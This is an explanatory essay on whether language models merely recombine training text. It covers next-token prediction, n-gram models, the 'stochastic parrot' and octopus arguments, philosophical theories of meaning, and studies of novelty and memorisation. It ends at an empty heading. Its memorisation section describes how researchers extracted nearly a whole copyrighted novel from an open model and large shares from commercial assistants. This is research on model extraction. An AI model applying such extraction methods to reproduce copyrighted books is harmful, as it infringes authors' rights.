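# Do language models only recombine existing text, or do they build structured representations and pursue goals?

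## What does a language model do, and what is in dispute?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. It can write by picking one of the probable words, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on very large language models, and people disagree about what happens inside these models when they produce a fluent answer.

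Both sides agree on how a language model works at a basic level. According to the recombination view, a model assembles its output from pieces of its training text based on how often they occur together, without using any further structure. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) quotes the ethicist David Leslie, who wrote that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". According to the structure view, training produces internal patterns that represent things beyond the wording of the text, and these patterns shape the output.

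### From text to the next word

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pieces need not make sense on their own. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of values set during training. Tokens with related uses end up with similar vectors. In an illustration from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "sweet" lies close to "honey" and "candy" and further from "fried".

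At this stage "bat" has the same vector in a story about cricket as in one about caves. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current large models, revises the vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes, for every token, a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, with more weight on the more relevant ones. If "baseball" came earlier, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features and keep its sporting ones. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), attention can bring information from "class" to "it". Each layer runs many attention units, called heads, in parallel, and a head can specialise in one relation, such as that between a verb and its subject. A small network then transforms each vector, and the next layer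 starts from the result.

From the last vector the model computes a score u for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(u(i)) / Σⱼ exp(u(j))

*Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of this using the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, respectively.

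A sampling procedure then chooses a word. Always taking the most probable word produces dull, repetitive text, while drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities picks odd, unlikely words too often. A common compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. This setting is relevant to the complaint that language models can only write the average of the internet. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, replies that a model has a whole distribution over continuations, and that the bland voice of many assistants usually reflects cautious settings, instructions and later training.

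### Training

The values inside the network are its parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives running text and computes a probability for each next token, and the training program compares that with the token that really follows. The measure of error, or loss, over a passage with T predictions is

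L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T. If "all" really does follow "So long and thanks for", the loss at that point is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. Had the next word been "that", it would have been −log 0.08, about 2.53. The training program works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower the loss, makes the change and moves on. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers.

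The loss formula measures how good a prediction is, regardless of how the network arrives at it. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of text that a model has to complete, such as "The square root of 4 is" and "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by". A network could lower its loss on the first example by storing the phrase or by learning a procedure for taking square roots. Much of the dispute is about whether training tends to produce stored phrases or procedures of this kind.

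Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then post-train the model, a process that Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model is still trained to predict tokens, but on requests paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected by a person or another model, and makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains multi-step reasoning on problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics. All three stages change the same parameters that pretraining set. Lin stresses this to counter the common picture of post-training as a removable filter on top of a neutral core.

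Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model only predicts words because that is its training objective. The argument is flawed because it omits post-training and assumes that the objective that shaped a system fully describes what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, whose simple criteria of survival and reproduction led to territorial defence and social bonds. These replies show that the training objective alone does not establish the recombination view, but they are not evidence for the structure view, because a simple objective can also produce a simple mechanism. Only a study of the trained model can show which kind of mechanism training has produced.

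A language model by itself only outputs tokens. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in software that treats some outputs as commands to search, open a file or run a program. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from the longer text. The cycle then repeats. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a code-writing model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The score measures the whole system, so it is little evidence about what the model contains, but it does show that next-token prediction can steer a sequence of actions when the results are fed back as text.

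### A model made of word pairs

The simplest kind of language model has no vectors or layers, only a table of counts. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words, and a bigram model uses runs of two: it estimates the probability of each word from the single word before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the rule as

P(b | a) = C(a b) / C(a)

where C(a b) is the number of times that b comes directly after a in the training text, and C(a) is the number of times that a occurs. Suppose that the whole training text is four sentences:

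- The key to the cabinet is old.
- The keys to the cabinet are old.
- The cabinet is here.
- The keys are here.

With a mark for the start of each sentence and another for its end, the counts give these probabilities:

| After | the next word is |
|---|---|
| start | the (1) |
| the | cabinet (3/6), keys (2/6), key (1/6) |
| key | to (1) |
| keys | to (1/2), are (1/2) |
| to | the (1) |
| cabinet | is (2/3), are (1/3) |
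| is | old (1/2), here (1/2) |
| are | old (1/2), here (1/2) |
| old | end (1) |
| here | end (1) |

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. "The keys are old" is a good sentence that appears nowhere in the training text, yet the model gives it a probability of 1 × 2/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/12. About one in twelve of the sentences the model writes will be this one.

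The model does worse with longer sentences. It gives "The keys to the cabinet are old" a probability of 1/72 and "The keys to the cabinet is old" a probability of 1/36, even though the correct sentence appears word for word in the training text. It predicts the verb from "cabinet" alone, and "is" follows "cabinet" more often than "are" does. Researchers test large models on this kind of sentence, as Millière and Buckner explain, because the verb must agree with a noun other than the nearest one.

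Counting longer runs would fix this case, since in runs of five words only "are" follows "keys to the cabinet". But the table has no entry for "keys to the old cabinet", so it must be built from more text, and each further word of context requires more text still.

### How many contexts there are

A realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different contexts of 20 tokens. A training text of 15 trillion tokens contains at most 15 trillion of them, which is fewer than one in 10⁸⁰.

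Nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ possible contexts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. Even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ contexts of 20 tokens, more than six million times as many as the training text can hold, and a conversation with an assistant can run to thousands of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin likewise conclude that even the entire web is too small to yield good counts for whole sentences, because people keep making up new ones.

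In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses intelligently by looking up each exchange in a complete table of all possible exchanges. No language model works like this. When a model responds sensibly to a sequence of 20 tokens that was not in its training data, it must be using something more general than that exact sequence.

That something could be as simple as a counting program's method of falling back on a shorter run of words that does occur in its data. Infini-gram, a 2024 project that Jurafsky and Martin describe, computes counts for runs of any length over 5 trillion tokens. That something could also be a rule of grammar, or some internal record of the situation the text describes. All of these are consistent with the arithmetic, which rules out the complete table.

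### Five separate claims

Someone who calls a language model a "stochastic parrot", or says it only rearranges what others have written, may be making any of several claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

The simplest explanation of a language model's output is that the model copies it from its training text. For example, a user might ask for a poem about a harbour and get one copied line for line from an anthology in that text. Anyone who has the training text can search it for matches, and models do reproduce some passages word for word.

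A different claim is that the process uses only surface statistics, meaning facts about which words tend to occur near which others. This is exactly true of the bigram model, yet it wrote "The keys are old" without copying it, so new wording is not evidence against the claim. Better evidence comes from the model's internal activity, or from cases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular but the subject, which determines the verb, is plural.

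Others accept that language models write new sentences but deny that they produce new ideas. For example, a model might write a new sentence explaining that the moon causes the tides. Refuting this view would require a model to produce something like a proof or a hypothesis that no one had already put forward. Searching for matching words is not enough to determine whether a model has done this, because an old idea can be expressed in new words.

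Another claim is that a language model means nothing by what it writes. When a model writes "I am sorry for your loss", the sentence has a meaning in English regardless of what produced it. The dispute is about whether the model means anything by it, as a friend who wrote the same words would. Showing that the model copied the words would not settle this either, since a bride who repeats her vows after the registrar copies every word and means what she says.

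The last claim is that language models do not pursue goals. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software until it passes its tests. The agent edits a file, runs the tests, receives an error message and edits the file again. One interpretation is that the agent is continuing a text in the way that records of programmers at work usually continue. Another is that the goal of passing the tests explains its behaviour, in which case we should expect it to find another route when the usual one fails. Whether the agent means anything by its words is a separate question. A chess program works towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but nobody supposes that it means anything by its moves.

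These claims also differ in how far experiments can decide them. Searching the training text can largely settle whether a model copied a passage. But Millière and Buckner point out that researchers hold different theories of what meaning and agency require, so they can agree on every measurement of a system and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it has them.

A model can recombine old material and still have structure, because grammar itself combines old parts by rule. A speaker with a finite stock of words and rules can produce a practically unlimited number of sentences, which linguists call the productivity of language. "The key to the cabinet in the hall is old" contains no new word, and a rule ties "is" to "key" across the six words between them. The bigram model also combines old words, but it chooses each word based only on the one before it and has no such rule. Supporting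 the recombination view therefore requires evidence both that the parts are old and that nothing beyond their co-occurrence governs how a model combines them.

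## Does learning from text alone rule out meaning?

The best-known argument that a language model cannot learn what words mean comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding (NLU) by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Their argument is based on the kind of data the models learn from, so if they are right, a larger model or longer training on the same kind of data would make no difference.

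### The argument from form

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Language has both form and meaning. Form is the part we can observe, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model consists of form alone.
3. A learner that has only form to work with cannot discover how form relates to anything outside language.
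4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

Bender and Koller write meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. If a guest in a stuffy room says "It's warm in here", the intent may be to get someone to open a window. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning that stays the same across occasions, in this case that the temperature is high. A web page contains the expressions but not the people and physical surroundings involved.

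*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that this definition itself rules out understanding in any system that deals only in form. But a definition cannot show what a learner can work out from partial evidence. For example, someone who overhears one side of a phone call can often guess the other. Bender and Koller would reply that the listener can do this only because she already knows what people talk about on the phone, and their main thought experiment uses a learner who lacks that knowledge.

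Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen land and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well because it follows patterns. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can still pass for B by sending the kind of praise B used to send. Then A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give a useful answer.

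*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) summarises the argument as the claim that the octopus's shallow understanding must show once the questions get complicated enough. This prediction about behaviour has not held up well for language models. According to a comment on the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Koller held that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Current assistants complete it easily, and they give sensible advice about bears. A defender can answer that the octopus overheard only two people, while a language model has learned from bear-safety advice across the web. That may be so, but a defender who says this concedes that hard questions do not reliably expose a lack of understanding.

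*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. The octopus joins the conversation out of loneliness, so it must already have some concept of communication and a desire for it. Readers' intuitions about such an animal may not apply to a language model. The paper concedes, however, that no language model can by itself understand an instruction in the sense of carrying it out in the world.

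In a second example, Bender and Koller imagine a model that learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They expect the model to fail if asked for a program's output because, they argue, nothing in the code connects it to its effects. But real code does contain some information about its effects, because programmers write tests into it, such as a line asserting that the square of 3 equals 9.

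*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) examines how much a learner could gain from assertions like these. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner that can check which expressions are equal can build internal representations that preserve those equalities. If an expression's value can change with context, as the value of the variable x does, there are languages for which no procedure can do this. English is full of context-dependent words, so the negative result supports Bender and Koller's view. However, it concerns exact recovery, and people do not recover each other's meanings exactly either. The positive result is also limited, because the learner can represent which expressions share a meaning and which differ, but has no access to what they refer to.

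Bender also appeals to how children learn, noting in slides for a 2023 lecture that babies need interaction and that exposure to a language through television or radio alone is not enough. This is evidence about what human infants require, but it does not show what a different kind of learner could extract from trillions of words.

### The stochastic parrot

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means involving chance. The paper is mainly about the environmental impact of large models, the prejudices in internet text and the difficulty of documenting huge datasets. On understanding, it adopts the 2020 paper's conclusion that language models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating linguistic form. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together forms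 from its training data, according to probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

They also denied that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the world, in communicative intent or in a model of the reader's state of mind. Their claim about the world goes further than the octopus argument, because researchers can check it by looking inside a trained model for a record of the situation a text describes.

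Bender and colleagues used the phrase partly to warn readers that people tend to find meaning in text where there is none. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender explains that when we know a language well, we stop noticing its form and seem to experience the meaning directly. We work out by reflex what an author must have believed and wanted to convey, and we do the same with synthetic text. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that companies encourage this through design, for example by having chatbots write "I" and display the moving dots that usually mean a person is typing.

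Bender and one of her coauthors restated their position in 2026. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a post from May, Bender calls the phrase "stochastic parrots" a description rather than an argument or a hypothesis. She says a language model's output is usually a remix of its training text, not a regurgitation of it. She also allows that models trained on both images and text may have a very thin kind of understanding.

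Even as a description, the phrase can be disputed, because descriptions can be inaccurate. Any system that samples its words from a distribution combines forms according to probabilities, so that part is true of language models. The dispute is over whether they do so without reference to meaning. The remark about remixing makes clear that Bender is not claiming that models merely copy. Her allowance for images follows from the 2020 definition, because a picture of a dog beside the word "dog" gives the model at least part of the missing half of the pair. Many current models train on images, and the original argument from form does not cover them.

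Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper under a pseudonym, limits the phrase "stochastic parrot" in another way. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜* (2026), she applies it to language models but not to AI systems, which may combine a language model with search engines, calculators and other software. She says the phrase was meant to name the faulty inference that language models are intelligent because they produce fluent language, which people associate with intelligence. The inference is faulty, but its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

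The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts that extra software changes much. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) considers a model that can look up whether a train has left the station. He says this makes the model more useful, but the state of the train still reaches it as text, like any other prompt. One difficulty with this reply is that everyone learns about trains through signals of some kind, including passengers who read the departure board. For Bender and Koller, what matters is whether the learner has a connection to the thing itself, and a live timetable, unlike an old web page, changes when the train leaves.

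### Six positions

The philosophical replies differ over what a word needs to have meaning. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts them by two kinds of semantics. Inferential semantics concerns how pieces of language relate to each other, such as how buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns how language relates to the things it is about. Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and adds his own, which is the last in the table.

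| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no |
| Inferential role | yes | no |
| Internal structure | yes | yes, because the model's representations match the structure of the world |
| Shared history | yes | yes, because the model's words descend from people who used them to refer |
| Human feedback | yes | only for chatbots, which learn from people's responses |
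| Søgaard's combination | yes | yes, through internal structure for some words and shared history for others |

Søgaard places Bender and Koller in the top row. He suspects that people who hold this position would, if pressed, accept the one in the second row, because language models do well on tests of synonyms, analogies and whether one sentence follows from another.

### What the training objective leaves open

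A shorter argument for the top row is that a model trained only to predict forms can contain only facts about forms. This argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Søgaard identifies the missing step, which the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland spelled out in 1990: "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics." He regards this as an empirical claim that may be false. A system trained to predict forms might come to represent what they are about if that improves its predictions.

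Søgaard also argues that a language model does not have enough memory to store its training text, so it has to guess, and that good guessing requires semantics. The last claim needs more support, because the bigram model also guesses at sentences that were not in its training text, using only its table of counts. Limited memory forces a model to generalise, but it does not determine whether the model generalises about wording or about the things the words refer to.

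The charge of fallacy does little to weaken Bender and Koller's argument, because their third premise is about the training data. If text contained no usable information about anything outside it, a model trained only on text could not learn that information under any objective. So their opponents have to show either that text does contain such information or that meaning does not require it.

### Meaning as inferential role

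According to inferential-role theories, the meaning of an expression consists in its relations to other expressions. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend this view of language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They point out that many meaningful terms have no discernible referent. It is hard to say what object "however" or "justice" refers to, but easy to tell whether somebody uses these words competently. If meaning consists in that competence, text is the right material to learn it from.

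The standard reply is the grounding objection, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad put forward in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). In his example, someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words. Harnad concluded that some symbols must connect to the world through the senses before the rest can have meaning.

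The objection is strongest for words such as "red" and much weaker for words such as "however" and "justice". A model can learn from text that scarlet is a shade of red and that ripe strawberries are red, yet be unable to pick out a red thing. A person blind from birth is in a similar position. She lacks something that sighted speakers have, but we do not usually say that she fails to understand the word. Unlike a text-only model, however, she has other senses that connect her vocabulary to the world.

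Søgaard adds that the border between syntax and inferential semantics is hard to find in practice. A model that has learned to separate nouns from verbs can look much like one that has learned to separate things from processes. He proposes that a model has inferential semantics if and only if it has a world model, meaning a broad network of concepts whose connections we can interpret. A model that knew only a few word pairs would not qualify.

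### Reference inherited from the people who wrote the text

The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still use the name to talk about him. The speaker learned the name from others, who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to people who knew Feynman. What the name refers to depends on this history, and the speaker does not need to have an accurate description in mind. Views of this kind are called externalism because they hold that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

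Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). The models' training data is text, but most of the names in it trace back to people who used them to refer. When a model writes "Feynman", the word may therefore refer to Feynman for the same reason that it does when a poorly informed person says it. By contrast, an ant's track in the sand that happens to spell "Feynman" has no connection to anyone who ever used the name.

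Externalists accept that the model has had no contact with the world but deny that it needs any. Søgaard thinks this view is too permissive. If a causal connection to human text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would qualify too. He also describes two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on an accidental link between Benny and doors. Their histories are the same, so externalism gives no reason to say that one understands the sentence better.

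An externalist can accept this, because reference and understanding are different things. A photocopied biography of Feynman refers to him, for example, even though the photocopier does not. In a 2024 paper, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models with libraries and explore the idea that a model's new sentences have derivative meaning because they are built from the words of people who meant something. It is harder to say whether the model itself refers to anything. Kripke required a speaker who takes over a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person he got it from. Anyone who doubts that language models intend anything will say that they fail this condition. If they do fail it, Mandelkern and Linzen's reply does not undermine Bender and Koller's claim about understanding.

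### Reference through internal structure

Given a list of the distances between a thousand cities, each with an invented name, you can draw a map of them, though you won't know which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. If you then turn and flip your map until its dots line up with those on a real one, you can tell which invented name belongs to Paris, because only one fits its position.

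Something similar works with language models, because researchers can measure the distances between their word vectors. Søgaard cites experiments in which researchers matched the words of two languages by the shape of their vector spaces and built a bilingual dictionary without any translated sentences. Others have matched spaces built from text with spaces built from images or recordings of brain activity. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers results of this kind as evidence against the octopus argument, since a map from word vectors to a vision model's vectors can retrieve visual concepts from text alone. These results count directly against the third premise, because they show that text written by people carries a good deal of information about how the world is arranged.

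This may not amount to reference. The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928. If any matching structure counts, a match is trivial, because one can define relations that fit on any collection of enough objects. For example, one could assign "distances" to a thousand pebbles so that they mirror the map of Europe, but that wouldn't make the pebbles about Europe. Søgaard answers that the relations in a language model can't be defined at will. The model compares its vectors by a fixed measure, the angle between them, and the relations in a world model must correspond to recognisable ones such as distance in space or membership of a category.

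The philosopher Nicholas Shea adds a stricter condition, which Søgaard adopts, that the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at its task. If a driver has a map but follows road signs instead, the map does not explain how he got home. Søgaard cites studies in which models with more closely matching structure also performed better. This evidence is correlational. Changing a model's internal record of a situation and observing the output is a better test of whether the model uses that record.

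Søgaard claims only that language models can have what he calls weak referential semantics, a connection to some other representation of the world. Strong referential semantics would be a connection to the world itself. In the image experiments, researchers matched the language model's representations to representations of images. A text-only model has no image representations of its own, so it can't look at a dog, even though it has learned much of what it would need to recognise one.

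### Reference through human feedback

Some philosophers think that pretraining does not give words a referent but that later training can. Patrick Butlin argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that a chatbot can come to share our concepts because it relies on what people tell it. For example, a chatbot that learns from experts that whales are not fish must be disposed to stop treating them as fish. It then defers to its community as an ordinary speaker does.

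The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) similarly objects that the parrot phrase fits base models but not today's assistants, which behave very differently after their later training. The difference is real, but it does not show that the later training gave the models a link to the world. For example, if raters prefer answers that sound confident, a model can learn to sound confident without gaining such a link.

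Søgaard uses a thought experiment to argue against the idea that training on feedback is what gives a model understanding. Suppose a pretrained model already converses so well that this training changes none of its parameters. The pretrained model and the resulting chatbot are then identical, but on Butlin's view only the chatbot understands language. If people copied both models across the internet, only some of the identical copies would understand language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

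Two identical models can differ in reference if reference depends on history, as being money does. A forged banknote may match a genuine one down to the last fibre, but only the genuine one is money, because of where it came from. The thought experiment is a stronger objection to a claim about understanding, which most people take to be an ability, because it is odd to credit one of two identical machines with an ability that the other lacks.

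Training on checkable tasks affects Bender and Koller's argument more directly. A developer can reward a model for code that passes its tests when a computer runs it. The model then learns from what programs do, which was missing from the training data in the Java example. The second premise is therefore no longer true of models trained this way, at least for programming.

### What depends on the definition of meaning

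Researchers can test much of this. They can measure how closely a text-only model's arrangement of concepts matches one learned from images, check whether the model uses that arrangement, and find out what training on pictures or the results of running programs adds. Bender and Koller's third premise can also be tested where it implies that a text-only model must fail at something, and the failures they expected in arithmetic have not lasted.

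Researchers could agree that a model gives sound advice about bears, that its vector for "bear" lines up with pictures of bears, that altering this vector changes the advice in the expected way, and that the model learned the word from people who had met bears. They could still reach different conclusions about meaning without any of them being wrong about the model. A defender of inferential role will conclude that the model knows much of what "bear" means. A follower of Kripke may say that the word refers to bears and would do so even if the advice were terrible. Someone who requires a sensory link will deny that the model fully grasps the word, and someone who defines understanding as recovering a speaker's intent will want to know whether the model does that when A calls for help.

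The parrot claim mixes both kinds of question. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* divides it into versions that were valid for earlier systems but have since been refuted, versions that are still open but depend on philosophical commitments, and versions that no evidence could refute. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, come close to the last kind when they write that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. They are right as a point of logic, since a lookup table like Blockhead could perform flawlessly. But a critic who rules out performance as evidence has to name something else that would count, such as a certain internal structure or history of contact with the world. Bender names one such criterion in her allowance for models trained on images, which is whether the training data pairs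 words with anything besides more words.

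## How much of what language models write is copied?

Bender's claim that a language model's output is usually a remix and not a regurgitation is partly a claim about how much text models copy. Researchers have measured how closely a model's text matches its training text in wording and in content, and which passages the model can reproduce from memory. These measurements work best when the training text is available, so most of them use models whose developers published it, or books that a developer is known to have used.

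### Matching wording

The simplest way to measure copying is to check whether each run of n words in a model's output appears in the training text. McCoy and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023 in a set of tests called RAVEN, and defined novelty as the share of runs that do not appear in the training text. Merrill and colleagues extended the method in 2024 and also examined the probability a model assigns to runs that do appear.

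Measured novelty depends heavily on n. The bigram model's new sentence, "The keys are old", has 0% novelty at n = 2 because all of its two-word runs occur in the training text. Its novelty is 50% at n = 3, where one of its two three-word runs, "keys are old", is new, and 100% at n = 4. A model that is only a table of word counts can therefore produce text that is 100% novel by this measure.

The measure also misses reuse. If someone copies a page and changes every tenth word, every run of ten words in the copy may be new.

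Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of novelty with the judgement of 26 professional writers in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from fiction in the *New Yorker* and half by two OLMo models, whose training text is public. Each OLMo passage retold a summary of a *New Yorker* passage. For thousands of short expressions, the writers recorded whether the expression made sense on its own, fitted the passage and was original. An expression counted as creative if it passed all three tests.

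The researchers also scored the same expressions by counting. They used infini-gram to estimate the probability of each word from the longest run of words just before it that occurs in the training text, and counted expressions made of improbable words as novel. The odds that a writer called an expression creative roughly doubled with each standard deviation of n-gram novelty. Only 7% of all ratings were "creative", which partly explains why about 91% of the ratings given to the most novel quarter of expressions were not. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, which is stronger evidence that the two measures differ. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words in an ordinary order and gets its force from the story around it.

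Some of the models' novel expressions were errors. In the OLMo passages, more unusual expressions were less likely to fit their context, a pattern that did not appear in the human passages. In a small follow-up, a newer model made a similar error when it described a man who says his morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs".

Even an apt new phrase need not contain a new idea, so n-gram counts cannot show whether models produce any.

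### Matching content

To catch paraphrases, a researcher has to compare what texts say. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, do this with an embedding function φ, a program that turns a whole passage into a single vector so that passages with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. They define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the closest document d in the training corpus C:

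novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the nearest document has a cosine of 0.9 with the output, the output's novelty is 0.1.

A number like 0.1 means little by itself, because anything written about a common subject will resemble something in a huge corpus. The researchers therefore put human writing that was not in the corpus through the same procedure and used it as a yardstick:

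calibrated similarity = similarity of the model's text / median similarity of the human text

A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the training text as new human writing is, and a higher score means it is less novel.

They applied this to the 360-million- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training text. For each output, the program first retrieves the 100 most similar chunks of the corpus, then compares them with the output in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. For open-ended writing, they compared the models' output with 1,210 long human-written documents from Reddit and academic papers.

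When SmolLM continued the first 1,000 tokens of one of these documents, the calibrated similarity of its text was about 1, meaning it was roughly as novel as the human text. SmolLM2's text was slightly less novel. For both families, the output was closer to the training text when the models wrote without any context. The similarity also extended over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had reported. Paraphrasing could explain this, because changing one word breaks a matching run but barely changes the vector of a 500-token passage.

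Because nonsense can also be novel, Davydov and colleagues ran further tests in which they kept only answers that passed a correctness check or, for rewriting tasks, overlapped enough with a reference text. Solutions to school mathematics problems stayed close to the training text, as expected, since there are few sensible ways to write out a calculation. Answers to general questions varied more. Instruction-tuned models usually produced more novel text than the base models they came from, most clearly in the SmolLM2 family.

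Part of the extra novelty in that last result may be error that the filter let through, as one of their examples suggests. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the SmolLM2 base model answered that it is not harmful and scored 4.88, far closer to the training text than the reference answer was. The tuned model answered that gum can block the digestive system and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct, but the tuned model's answer fits badly with the reference answer, which is that the gum passes through.

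A more basic limit of the method is that a close neighbour in the corpus is not necessarily a source. The human documents have neighbours there too, though the people who wrote them did not learn to write from SmolLM's training data. Two passages can also have similar vectors because they share a subject, even if they argue opposite things about it. A score of 1 means only that a model is on par with a sample of Reddit posts and academic papers, much of which repeats what others have said.

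### Reproducing whole books

Both of these methods start from text a model wrote and look for it in the training text. Studies of memorisation instead start from a passage in the training text and test whether the model can reproduce it.

In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens from a document, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. It is possible to calculate the probability of this without generating any text, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token:

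p = p(w₅₁ | w₁ … w₅₀) × p(w₅₂ | w₁ … w₅₁) × … × p(w₁₀₀ | w₁ … w₉₉)

The probability that a model generates a particular continuation is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token, so it falls quickly as the continuation gets longer. If a model assigns each correct token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token continuation has a probability of about 0.5%.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran this test on 200 books and 14 models with public parameters in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved through each book ten characters at a time and counted a continuation as memorised if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

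Most models had memorised very little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of the 405-billion-parameter model. At a stricter threshold of 1%, its memorised continuations covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 0.4% for Pythia 12B, which was also trained on the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* but less than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*.

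The researchers then tried to extract the whole Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They gave it the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a procedure that tracks several of the most probable continuations at once and finally picks the best. After every 50 tokens, they added the result to the model's input and continued. They inserted the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The output was a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

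This result is evidence that language models store copies of some of what they read, but it is hard to generalise from it to everything a model writes. In a random sample of passages from the collection that contained these books, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6%. The test also makes copying more likely because it supplies the exact 50 tokens that came before, which few people would do when asking for help with a letter.

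Commercial assistants can reproduce long passages too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used plain requests to recover 76.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both from 2025. Most trials in the study recovered 10% of a book or less.

### When a match counts as memorisation

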